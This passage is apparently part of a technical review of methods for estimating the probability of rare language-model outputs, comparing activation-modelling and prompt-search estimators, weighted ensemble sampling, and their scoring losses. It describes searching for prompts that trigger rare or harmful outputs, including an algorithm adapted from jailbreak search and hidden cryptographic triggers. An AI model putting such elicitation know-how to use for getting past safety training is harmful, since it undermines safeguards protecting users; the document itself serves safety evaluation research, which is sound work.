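The evidence against the prior is more direct. Parulekar and Liu took 12 target tokens from each of three input distributions, using the two-layer model, and ran GA-AMLS once per token with four versions of the prior. They counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. For the prompts made of hexadecimal digits, the hardest of the three, the results were:

| Degrees of freedom of the prior | Variance of each coordinate at scale 1 | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
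|---|---|---|
| 3 (heaviest tail) | 3 | 0% |
| 5 (default) | 1.67 | 8% (1 of 12) |
| 10 | 1.25 | 50% (6 of 12) |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 1 | 92% (11 of 12) |

The prior made little difference for the other two input distributions. One of them, made of English words, was among the three combinations where underestimation had been most frequent, but the default prior produced no severe underestimate there. This may be because 12 tokens are too few to show how often the failure occurs.

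Parulekar and Liu conclude that heavy tails are essential for reaching the rarest targets. The sampler was the same in every row, so the results show that the choice of prior can decide whether an estimate is usable, but not that the shape of the tail is responsible. The published algorithm uses scale 1, and if this test did too, each step towards a Gaussian also reduced the variance. That change alone could have an effect of this size, since at distance 6 a Gaussian with variance 5/3 has about 1,700 times the tail probability of one with variance 1. Rerunning the test with every prior scaled to variance 1 would separate the two explanations.

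The test also counts only underestimates. A prior that gave every rare token far too much probability would get the best possible score, 0%, so the first row is not evidence that 3 degrees of freedom would be more accurate overall. Parulekar and Liu describe the default of 5 as a compromise.

In their last test, they replaced the independent coordinates with a multivariate Student-t distribution, also with 5 degrees of freedom. A sample from it is a Gaussian vector with every coordinate divided by the same random number, so when that number is small, all the coordinates tend to be extreme at once. This change reduced the share of severe underestimates on the hexadecimal prompts from 8% to 0%, and the other two prompt distributions stayed at 0%.

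The drop from 8% to 0% comes from a single token improving, which is weak evidence that real activations have this kind of dependence. The joint prior also gives more probability to most distant regions. For a boundary at distance 5 in a direction that weights all coordinates equally, its tail probability is about 35 times the default's, so it would raise many estimates whether or not they were too low. Its practical advantage is that it is the same in every direction, so the estimate no longer depends on how the researcher whitened the activations. Its drift is as easy to compute as the default's.

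## Searching for prompts instead, and using activations only as a guide

QLD and GA-AMLS don't need a prompt that triggers the target token, but the accuracy of their estimates depends on their assumptions about activations. Importance sampling makes no such assumptions because it counts only real prompts that produce the token, but it has to find those prompts. It does this by drawing from a distribution in which they are common, then correcting the estimate for the change in distribution.

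### The importance-sampling identity

Write D(x) for the probability of prompt x under the input distribution, and let h(x) be 1 if the model emits the target after x and 0 otherwise. Let q be another distribution over prompts, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

p = Σₓ D(x) h(x) = Σₓ q(x) × [D(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over prompts drawn from q, so we can estimate it by drawing n prompts from q, giving each the weight w(x) = D(x)/q(x), summing the weights of those that trigger the target, and dividing by n. The estimate is unbiased if q gives some probability to every triggering prompt that D can produce.

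*Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposal with the lowest variance, which in this problem is D restricted to the triggering prompts. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal, because constructing it requires knowing all the triggering prompts and p itself, but practical methods try to approximate it.

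In the earlier four-token password example, each position has 100 equally likely tokens, so p = 10⁻⁸. If q picks the correct token half the time in each position, a prompt from q contains the password with probability 1/16, and each prompt that does has weight (0.01/0.5)⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The average over all prompts is 10⁻⁸, which equals p. About 1,500 runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with ten billion for naive sampling.

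Now suppose a second password, with a different token in every position, also triggers the target, so p is 2 × 10⁻⁸. The same q produces the second password about once in 1.5 billion prompts, with a weight of about 15. The estimator is still unbiased, because this large weight makes up the difference on average. But practically every run returns about 10⁻⁸, so repeated runs agree with one another at half the true value. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage.

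### ITGIS: reweighting each position separately

Wu and Hilton's two search methods differ in how they construct q. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the token positions independent, as they are in the benchmark's input distributions, and changes the token probabilities at each position. If Dᵢ(v) is the original probability of token v at position i, the new one is

qᵢ(v) ∝ Dᵢ(v) × exp(sᵢ(v)/T).

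The score sᵢ(v) is a gradient averaged over prompts from q. It approximates how much the target's logit would rise, on average, if position i contained v. T controls how far q departs from D and is unrelated to the decoding temperature. At T = 1, a token that scores 3 higher than another becomes about 20 times more likely relative to it.

The scores depend on q and q depends on the scores, so ITGIS refines them together:

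1. Start with all scores at 0, which makes q equal to D.
2. Draw 256 prompts from q, run the model on them, and compute the gradient of the target's logit for each.
3. Calculate this batch's importance-sampling estimate.
4. Update the scores with a moving average of the gradients, in which each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the next.
5. Repeat for 256 batches and average their estimates.

Each batch's q depends only on earlier batches, so the final average is unbiased. It can still be very noisy because a prompt's weight is a product over all its positions. If the weight at each of 30 positions is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about 9.

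ITGIS assumes that each token contributes to the target's logit roughly independently of the others. Wu and Hilton give a counterexample in which the logit is high only when the last two tokens match. With 100 equally likely tokens, no token raises the logit more than another on average, so the scores leave q unchanged. If q did become concentrated on one matching pair, it would miss the other 99, and the typical estimate would be about 100 times too low.

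Wu and Hilton chose T separately for each model and input distribution, using 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. For the four-layer model on hexadecimal prompts, the best value was 5, the highest they tried. At T = 5, a token whose score is 3 higher than another's is only 1.8 times more likely, which suggests that average gradients helped little here.

### MHIS: walking through whole prompts

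Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole prompts by the target's logit:

q(x) = D(x) × exp(zₜ(x)/T) / Z.

This proposal, q, can favour combinations of tokens, such as matching pairs. But the constant Z, which makes the probabilities sum to 1, is a sum over all possible prompts, so MHIS can't sample from q directly and takes a random walk instead. Each step picks a position at random and proposes a new token there, favouring tokens that the gradient predicts will raise the target's logit. An accept-or-reject rule like the one in GA-AMLS makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to q, if it runs for long enough. Z cancels out of this rule. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm that searches for prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

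The weights still require Z. Since w(x) = Z × exp(−zₜ(x)/T) and the weights average 1 under q, the samples themselves provide an estimate of it. The whole calculation reduces to

estimate = Σ exp(−zₜ(x)/T) over the triggering samples / Σ exp(−zₜ(x)/T) over all samples.

The pseudocode in Wu and Hilton's appendix mistakenly uses the reciprocal of the weight, but their main formula is right. They run 32 walks in parallel, discard the first 1,024 steps of each, and keep the next 2,048. This gives 65,536 samples from about 98,000 model runs, plus the gradient computations.

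MHIS assumes that the walks reach all the important kinds of triggering prompt within 3,072 steps. It also assumes that a high target logit is a good sign that the model will output the target. The second assumption can fail if the prompts that raise the target's logit raise a competing token's logit even more.

### Zero estimates and their use

Both methods return 0 if none of their samples triggers the target. If a four-token password affects the logit only when all four tokens are correct, the gradients on other prompts don't point toward it, and the search is hardly better than naive sampling. A zero estimate could therefore mean that the token is impossible or that the search failed. A positive estimate comes with prompts that trigger the target, which a developer can inspect.

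Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding harmful prompts can become an importance-sampling estimator if its weights can be computed. Training a model to lower such an estimate is essentially the same as existing adversarial training, because it trains the model on the bad prompts that the search found. Lowering an estimate based on activations, by contrast, could reduce the probability of bad behaviour that no search has found.

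### The hash argument

Wu and Hilton use this weakness of search to argue for modelling, with the example of a model that outputs a 256-bit hash. Nobody knows a much better way to find a prompt with one particular hash than trying about 2²⁵⁶ inputs. Finding a prompt whose hash is close to the target doesn't help, because changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the hash. Every feasible search therefore gives an estimate of 0, while the presumption of independence gives a sensible one.

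Knowing one triggering prompt wouldn't be enough to estimate the probability. Suppose prompts consist of 300 random bits, and someone chooses the target output by hashing a prompt they know. About 2⁴⁴ prompts should share that output, but the known prompt accounts for only 2⁻³⁰⁰ of the probability. An estimate based on that prompt alone would be too low by a factor of about 2⁴⁴.

The argument is sound, but its modelling comes from a person who knows the function is a hash. QLD wouldn't find the answer. Its smallest positive estimate at the standard budget is 2⁻³², so it would almost certainly return 0 as well.

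Trained language models have so far been much easier to search than hash functions. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, both search methods beat QLD and GLD. Gradients evidently helped the search, at least for tokens that nobody had tried to make hard to trigger. ITGIS did worse on the larger models, which hints that searching gets harder as models grow. Wu and Hilton attribute the decline to more complex interactions between tokens. But MHIS, which allows for interactions, continued to perform well, and the largest model had only four layers.

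A large model could still contain something like a hash, for example a trigger that requires the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. Search would fail there, but so would fitting a distribution to the final activations, as with the password. The hash example differs from these cases because ordinary prompts show the same random-looking behaviour as the rare one, so they are a good guide to its probability. The hash argument is therefore a good reason to look for alternatives to search, but provides little support for the particular activation models in QLD and GA-AMLS.

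### Weighted ensemble sampling

A search can also use activations as a guide without assuming a distribution for them. Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues applied to language models in October 2026, uses hidden states to choose which partly written texts get more computation. The estimate is still a weighted count of real texts, and the weights are exact.

The prompt is fixed, the model's answer is random, and the event is an answer that scores above a threshold on some measure, such as a toxicity classifier. The method works as follows:

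1. Start N empty answers, called walkers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every walker by a few tokens, sampling in the ordinary way.
3. Sort the walkers into bins, for example by clustering their hidden states.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of new walkers. Draw them from the bin's old walkers in proportion to weight, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them.
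5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are nearly complete, let the model finish them, and add up the weights of those in which the event occurs.

Suppose there are eight walkers of weight 1/8, seven in an ordinary bin and one in a promising bin. After step 4, each bin has four walkers. Those in the ordinary bin weigh 7/32 each, and those in the promising bin weigh 1/32 each. If only one walker ends in the event, and it comes from the promising bin, the estimate is 1/32. With eight ordinary samples, the smallest possible positive estimate is 1/8.

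The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. A walker of weight w in a bin of total weight W has on average n × w/W copies among the bin's n new walkers. Each copy weighs W/n, so the copies together weigh w on average. Uninformative hidden states therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, whereas a wrong activation prior does bias the estimate in GA-AMLS.

Ideally, the bins would group partial answers by their probability of leading to the event, but nobody knows this probability. The classifier's score for the text so far is one substitute, but it is uninformative while the text is short. Liu and colleagues therefore use hidden states at first and switch to the score later.

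Their main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it would continue a given opening with a toxic story. Direct sampling of about a million stories put the probability at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run of weighted ensemble sampling used 14,336 samples, and the settings based on hidden states switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint:

| Basis for the bins | Error of the average over 40 runs | Runs returning 0 | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
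|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score throughout | 49.7% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random | 72.8% | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Layer 3, latest token | 4.3% | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token | 1.0% | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Layer 4, average over all tokens | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The errors in the second column are too small to mean much, because the reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories and has a relative error of about 28% itself. The differences between layers are well within this noise.

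Efficiency is the better comparison. The best setting is about as accurate as direct sampling with twice as many samples. A single run with that setting has a relative error of about 160%, compared with 237% for direct sampling. The method's clearer advantage is that it seldom returns 0, which direct sampling with 14,336 stories would do about 84% of the time. Most of its positive estimates are probably too low, and a few large ones offset them.

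Hidden states didn't always help. For another opening, with a reference probability of 4.39 × 10⁻⁵, the toxicity score alone had an error of 0.6%, compared with 3.7% for layer 4 and 14.4% for layer 1, though the reference is again too imprecise to rank them. Across all tests, Liu and colleagues found the average over all tokens in the final layer comparatively reliable.

They also tried the method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. The events were much more common, which makes it possible to compare the spread between runs with what direct sampling would give:

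| Probability of a harmful answer | Relative error of direct sampling | Spread of weighted ensemble estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 16% | 20% |
| 2.6% | 19% | 20% |
| 0.25% | 62% | 27% |

Only for the rarest event does weighted ensemble sampling have a clear advantage, and these spreads come from just five runs each.

The samples also remain useful if the definition of the event changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, making the event about six times more common, the layer 4 estimate was still within 1.2% of the reference. Estimates from two importance-sampling methods that had concentrated on the original event were about 60% too low because their samples under-covered the broader event.

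In principle, the same method could estimate p for a rare token. The walkers would be partial prompts, extended with tokens drawn from the input distribution, and the rare event would be that the target has the largest logit at the end of the full prompt. Liu and colleagues didn't test this. The method would help only if hidden states partway through a prompt predict the final logits, which is doubtful when the tokens are independent and the last few matter most.

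### Other estimators that sample text

Angell and colleagues also fix the prompt and let the answer vary. They estimate the probability that the model gives an answer that a judge model rates as harmful. To make such answers more common, they sample from a modified model, with a vector added to its hidden states. They then weight each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and modified models, which can both be computed exactly. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can mix the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

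The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The brute-force estimates came from 10,000 answers per prompt, and the comparison left out prompts whose brute-force estimate was 0. The method's accuracy far below 10⁻⁴ is therefore untested, although some published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². Rewording a request changed the estimates by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, so a low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts.

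Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events. They too fix the input and let the output vary, and the event can be any yes-or-no property of the output. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model with slightly altered weights. They use gradient-based training to make the event more common in this copy while limiting how far it departs from the original. The training needs no examples of the event, only a smooth measure of progress towards it.

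They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For events defined by the presence of a token, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate after training, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events.

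Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, fix a story opening and let the next 100 tokens vary. They mainly estimate the probability that a readability score falls within a given interval, and they do this for every interval at once. Their random walk repeatedly cuts the story at some point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours high or low scores. They run the walk with several strengths of this preference and combine the samples using weights that correct for it.

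For the same number of generated tokens, this method reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Doubling the length of the walks changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to their own events, it found no instances of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They think this is because successive texts differ only slightly, which makes isolated groups of triggering outputs hard to reach.

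Re and colleagues improve such estimates after sampling. Their method also works with random text, and it can estimate the average of any function of that text. It uses the next-token probabilities the model computed during sampling to average over tokens that could have been sampled but weren't. On Dorman and colleagues' readability intervals, this reduced the variance by a median of 12%, equivalent to adding about 900,000 samples to the existing 6.7 million.

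The gain was far larger when the event was a particular phrase appearing in text from GPT-2. At each point in a sampled text, the method calculates the probability that the phrase would come next, even if it didn't. For half of the phrases that Re and colleagues could compare reliably, the method needed at most 1.3% of the computation that direct sampling needed for the same precision. Phrases of seven or more tokens never appeared in four million direct samples, but the method gave a positive estimate for every one of them from 4,000 samples. This doesn't work for a model with argmax decoding, because its next-token probabilities are all 0 or 1.

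## How the estimates are scored and what the benchmark shows

Checking an estimate of a rare probability requires the true value, which normally takes too many runs to measure. Wu and Hilton measured it by using models small enough to run billions of times. Parulekar and Liu later tested GA-AMLS on the same models, prompts and range of probabilities, but they scored the estimates differently, and the prompt-search methods ranked last instead of first.

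### The benchmark

The models are transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and Python code. Each of the eight input distributions draws the tokens of a prompt independently of one another. The prompts consist of:

- hexadecimal digits
- fragments of Python names written in CamelCase
- Python tokens ending with a colon
- Python tokens beginning with "if"
- "He screamed" or "She screamed", followed by capital letters and punctuation
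- English words
- Spanish tokens
- lists such as "A for American R for Return"

For each of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² random prompts and counted how often it output each token. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hexadecimal prompts yielded only 159 such tokens on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model, so the benchmark has 5,926 targets. Each method could use about 2¹⁶ model runs.

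Parulekar and Liu developed GA-AMLS on four of the distributions and fixed its design before testing it on the other four. On the 1-layer model, it did about equally well on both groups, so there is little sign that they tuned it too closely to the first four.

### Itakura–Saito loss

Ordinary squared error measures absolute errors, so the most common tokens would decide the whole score. Wu and Hilton instead chose the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the truth. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, it is

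loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 0 for an exact estimate, about 6.7 for one ten times too low, and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For errors of a factor of 1,000, the figures are 992 and 5.9. It makes no difference whether the true probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. (A footnote in ARC's summary swaps p and p̂, which would make overestimates the expensive ones.)

The Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who is unsure of p minimises the expected loss by reporting the mean of their beliefs. For example, if they think p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, the best report is the mean, about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

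The main alternative is log-squared error, (ln p̂ − ln p)², which is about 5.3 for a tenfold error in either direction. It isn't proper in this sense, because the same forecaster would minimise it by reporting 10⁻⁷. That is a fiftieth of the mean and would badly understate the expected number of incidents. Wu reports that the first results look much the same under either loss.

### Zero estimates and the fit

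Both losses are infinite for an estimate of 0, so a single zero among 256 tokens makes a method's average infinite. ITGIS and MHIS, which search for prompts that trigger the token, often return zeros for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore changed every estimate x to

ax^c + b

before scoring it. The constant b replaces the zeros, a corrects estimates that are all too high or too low by the same factor, and c stretches or compresses their range on a logarithmic scale. Wu and Hilton chose the three constants separately for each method and distribution, to make the Itakura–Saito loss as small as possible.

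Each token was scored using constants fitted only to the other tokens, a procedure called leave-one-out cross-validation. This prevents a token's own probability from influencing the constants used to score it, but the fit still uses the true probabilities of up to 255 other rare tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that these would not be available in practice, since they are what the methods are supposed to estimate. A developer could fit the constants to more common tokens, whose probabilities are easy to measure, but would have to assume that the same correction holds for much rarer ones.

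Naive sampling returns 0 for nearly every target, and the fit turns all these zeros into the same number b. As a baseline, naive sampling therefore scores almost the same as the best constant guess, which under Itakura–Saito loss is the mean of the true probabilities.

### The first results

The table below shows the average losses on the 4-layer model over the eight distributions. Its last two columns give the uniform error that would produce the same loss.

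| Method | Average loss | Every estimate too low by a factor of | Every estimate too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.62 | 5.3 | 36 |
| GLD | 2.48 | 5.1 | 31 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 4.7 | 23 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 4.4 | 18 |
| MHIS | 1.48 | 3.8 | 11 |

MHIS reduces loss by 44% compared with the constant guess, while QLD reduces it by only 18%. Even the best method is far from precise, although its estimates were fitted to known answers.

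On the smaller models, both search methods also beat QLD, but ITGIS did better than MHIS. The results varied considerably between distributions. MHIS did especially well on the hexadecimal prompts and the lists, and ITGIS on the Spanish prompts. In his talk, Hilton attributes the variation to some distributions being much harder than others.

These results disappointed ARC, which had hoped to show the value of modelling activations. David Matolcsi, who contributed theoretical work to the project, called them a negative result for ARC's agenda, though not conclusive, in his answer to the question *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*. QLD contained some information about the rare tokens, since it beat the constant guess. But anyone who wanted the most accurate estimates and could apply the same fit had good reason to choose prompt search.

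### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu removed the fit and scored each method's raw estimates. For this they needed a loss that accepts zeros, so they designed the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. For one token it is

loss = p^(α − 2 − γ) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt,

where the integral runs from p to p̂. It adds up the distance from the true probability at every point between the truth and the estimate, and gives more weight to points near 0. The loss has three settings:

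- α sets the asymmetry. The larger it is, the more an underestimate costs compared with an equally large overestimate.
- ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is 0.
- γ gives extra weight to rare tokens. At γ = 1, a token ten times rarer counts ten times as much, and at γ = 0 there is no extra weight.

With γ = 0 and ε negligible, the loss depends only on the ratio between p̂ and p, because the factor in front of the integral cancels the effect of the token's rarity. At α = 2 it is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5 it is symmetric, and an error by a factor of m in either direction costs

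2(√m + 1/√m − 2).

| Error | α = 1.5 | α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) | Log-squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 | 48 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 | 48 |

SPB loss is a proper scoring rule at all these settings, and it uses the true probabilities only to compute the score, not to adjust an estimate beforehand.

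The loss function penalizes ordinary errors equally at every level of rarity, but its penalty for an estimate of zero grows with the true probability and depends on ε, which the scorer chooses. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu used ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹². By their formula, the penalty for a zero is then about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹, 334 if it is 10⁻⁷, and 3,377 if it is 10⁻⁵. With an ε a hundred times larger, the penalty at 10⁻⁷ would be only 30.

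### The July 2026 results

At α = 1.5 and γ = 0, the average losses over the eight distributions were:

| Layers | GA-AMLS | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 225.3 | 455.9 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 53.7 | 443.0 | 453.0 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 47.0 | 706.7 | 380.2 |

GA-AMLS has the lowest loss on all three models, though only narrowly on the 2-layer one. It beats QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. The four exceptions are the hexadecimal prompts and the English words, each on the 2-layer and 4-layer models.

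GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie on the 2-layer model almost entirely because of the hexadecimal prompts, where GA-AMLS has a loss of 273 and QLD 66. Averaged over the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS has a loss of 19 and QLD 52. GA-AMLS was also very sensitive to the shape and spread of its fitted distribution on the hexadecimal prompts, so choosing them better might give it a clear win on this model.

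Prompt search is competitive in some cases. On lists, ITGIS has a lower loss than QLD on both smaller models. Its loss of 26 on the 2-layer model is also lower than GA-AMLS's 29, but its loss on the 4-layer model is 940.

Parulekar and Liu's baselines don't include a constant guess, and adding one makes the results look much less impressive. The reference probabilities all lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so an estimate of 10⁻⁷ for every target would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. Its loss would be at most 16.2 on any token, which is lower than every average in the table. If the probabilities were spread evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, its average loss would be about 4.6.

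In practice, nobody can make this guess for an unfamiliar token, whose probability could be 10⁻³ or 10⁻³⁰. A constant also can't show which of two tokens is rarer. But the comparison shows how inaccurate the raw estimates are. A method would have an average loss of 17.3 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110, and QLD's 67.3 corresponds to a factor of nearly 1,300. Typical errors are smaller because the worst tokens contribute most to these averages.

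### QLD's overestimates

Parulekar and Liu's scatter plots show QLD's estimates shifted upwards as a whole, most strongly for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth on average but more scattered. Depending on the model and distribution, the standard deviation of the error in the base-10 logarithm of the probability is between 0.6 and 1.8 for QLD and between 0.7 and 3.1 for GA-AMLS.

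The α = 2 scores give an idea of how large QLD's overestimates are. When an estimate is too high by a large factor r, its loss at α = 2 is about ln(r) − 1. QLD's average loss for the 1-layer model on Python tokens ending with a colon is 5.3. If all its estimates there were too high, the geometric average of r was about 550. On English words with the 2-layer model, where QLD has its lowest loss of 3.1, the same calculation gives about 60.

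Because underestimates are so expensive at α = 2, QLD's upward bias protects it, and it overtakes GA-AMLS on all three models:

| Layers | GA-AMLS | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 670 | 7.9 | 83,800 | 312,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 2,017 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| 4 | 4,547 | 857 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best method depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. An auditor who fears underestimating a catastrophic risk might prefer QLD, while someone who has to investigate every alarm might prefer GA-AMLS.

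This is too generous to QLD. A worthless estimator that answered 1 for every token would have a loss between 10.5 and 19.7 at α = 2, lower than GA-AMLS's on every model and lower than QLD's on the two larger ones. The high losses come from a small number of severe underestimates, which a method can avoid by overestimating everything.

The problem gets worse at higher settings of α. Parulekar and Liu suggest values between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. At α = 3 and γ = 0, a tenfold overestimate has a loss of about 0.4 and no overestimate can exceed 0.5, so the loss hardly distinguishes a useful warning from an estimate of 1. SPB loss is still proper at these settings, so an exact estimate still scores best. But when every available method is far from exact, the ranking mostly shows which one avoids underestimates.

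QLD's high averages also come from a few failures. On the 4-layer model, its average loss is about 15 without the hexadecimal prompts and 857 with them. On the 2-layer model, its loss for these prompts is 14,600. QLD's smallest positive estimate is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a positive estimate can be at most 43,000 times too low. To reach an average of 14,600 without any zeros, the estimates for about a third of the tokens would have to be close to that limit, which doesn't fit QLD's much lower loss at α = 1.5. A single zero for a token with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁷ would be enough. These scores imply that QLD returned at least one zero, although Parulekar and Liu describe it as avoiding them.

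GA-AMLS can't return exactly 0, but an estimate far below ε gets nearly the same loss as 0 would. Its loss for the hexadecimal prompts on the 2-layer model is 152,000 at α = 2, so some of its estimates there must have been practically zero.

### Why the two rankings disagree

Wu and Hilton found that prompt search scored better than QLD, but Parulekar and Liu found that it scored much worse. The change of loss function doesn't explain this difference, because SPB loss at α = 2 is nearly the same as the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used, and QLD still scores much better than both search methods at that setting.

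Most of the difference comes from removing the fit. For example, a search method might give the exact probability of every token above 10⁻⁷ and 0 for every rarer one. If the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the fit would replace the zeros with about 2 × 10⁻⁸, a good guess for the rarer half. The average Itakura–Saito loss would then be about 0.4, much better than any method in Wu and Hilton's results. Without the fit, the same estimates would have an SPB loss of about 64 at α = 1.5, roughly the same as QLD's on the 1-layer model.

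The fit also helped QLD because it can correct a general tendency to overestimate. This bias grows as tokens get rarer, so QLD's estimates differ less between tokens than the true probabilities do. The exponent c can correct this by spreading the estimates out. Removing the fit hurt both kinds of method, but it hurt the search methods more.

Wu and Hilton's scores measure how much a method's output reveals about a token's probability to someone who already knows the probabilities of many similar tokens. Even an estimate of zero is informative to that person, because it suggests that the token is among the rarest. Parulekar and Liu's scores instead measure how good the estimate is when someone uses it without adjustment.

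The second question is closer to the situation of a developer, who has no list of known rare probabilities. But a sensible developer would read a zero from a failed search as "probably too rare for this search to find", and how heavily to penalize that zero relative to an estimate 500 times too high is a matter of judgement. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude. The search methods' losses fell steeply as ε grew, and at the largest values their position relative to the other methods shifted. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS still had the lowest loss on the 1-layer and 4-layer models at every value of ε, and remained about level with QLD on the 2-layer model.

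A smaller part of the change comes from the error in QLD's published search for the shortest accepting vector. The code should have ignored violations smaller than a set tolerance, to allow for rounding, but a missing minus sign made it treat constraints as violated when the point satisfied them by less than the tolerance. Wu and Hilton had mentioned minor tolerance errors in a footnote and didn't expect them to matter. Correcting this error could have narrowed the gap between QLD and prompt search under the original scoring, but it can't explain why the search methods' losses are so high.

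### Noise in the reference values

The benchmark's reference values are also estimates, obtained by counting. Their relative error is about 48% for a probability of 10⁻⁹, 15% for 10⁻⁸ and 4.8% for 10⁻⁷.

This noise is small compared with the methods' errors. Even for the rarest targets, its standard deviation is about 0.19 in the base-10 logarithm, while that of the estimates is at least 0.6. The noise is therefore too small to make an estimate that is 500 times too high look accurate.

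The choice of targets introduces a slight bias, because a token had to appear at least five times in the reference runs to qualify. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the intended range, would still qualify about 7% of the time, and its reference value would then be more than twice the true probability. The reference values of the rarest targets are therefore probably a little too high on average, which would make QLD's overestimates look slightly smaller than they are.

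Parulekar and Liu also broke down the losses at α = 1.5 by how often a token appeared in the reference runs. Each cell gives the loss of GA-AMLS first and that of QLD second:

| Appearances in 4.3 billion runs | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 18.2 / 138.6 | 18.5 / 108.0 | 18.6 / 95.3 |
| 20 to 49 | 18.6 / 96.1 | 17.4 / 76.0 | 16.2 / 71.6 |
| 50 to 199 | 16.2 / 72.8 | 20.7 / 50.6 | 12.3 / 44.7 |
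| 200 to 1,999 | 20.7 / 34.3 | 28.4 / 36.1 | 20.5 / 33.5 |
| 2,000 or more | 13.3 / 14.4 | 89.2 / 14.9 | 30.7 / 9.9 |

QLD's loss falls steadily as tokens become more common, while GA-AMLS's stays fairly level except in the last row. GA-AMLS clearly does better than QLD on tokens that appeared 50 to 199 times. The reference values for those tokens have an error of at most 14%, so noise alone doesn't explain its lead on rare tokens.

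It does poorly on the most common tokens in the two larger models, even though these should be the easiest, probably because of how SPB loss treats estimates close to zero. Such an estimate has a loss of about 30 for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ but more than 1,000 for one with a probability of 10⁻⁶, so a few severe failures among the common tokens can dominate the average.

Dropping the noisiest targets therefore changes the comparison mainly by removing the tokens on which QLD does worst. If one keeps only tokens with at least 50 appearances and pools them across distributions, the average losses work out as follows:

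| Layers | GA-AMLS | QLD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 31.1 |
| 4 | 22.6 | 26.6 |

QLD now does better on the 2-layer model, so Parulekar and Liu don't claim that GA-AMLS is always better under symmetric loss. When they gave rarer tokens more weight, with γ = 1 or 2, GA-AMLS still did better than QLD at α = 1.5 after this filtering. At α = 2, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed QLD's lead but didn't reverse it.

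### What an estimate costs

Wu and Hilton measure the budget in model runs, which does not reflect large differences in total compute. Estimating all 256 targets of a distribution takes 65,536 runs with QLD and about 25 million with MHIS.

Parulekar and Liu measured the time and arithmetic operations per target, excluding the shared runs that collect activations for QLD and GA-AMLS. GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and used 800 to 1,000 times as many operations. It took three to seven times as long as the search methods.

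Part of GA-AMLS's advantage over prompt search may therefore come from the extra computing time. With the same time per token, ITGIS and MHIS could draw several times as many samples, and some of their zero estimates would probably become positive.

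## Modelling the activations of every layer

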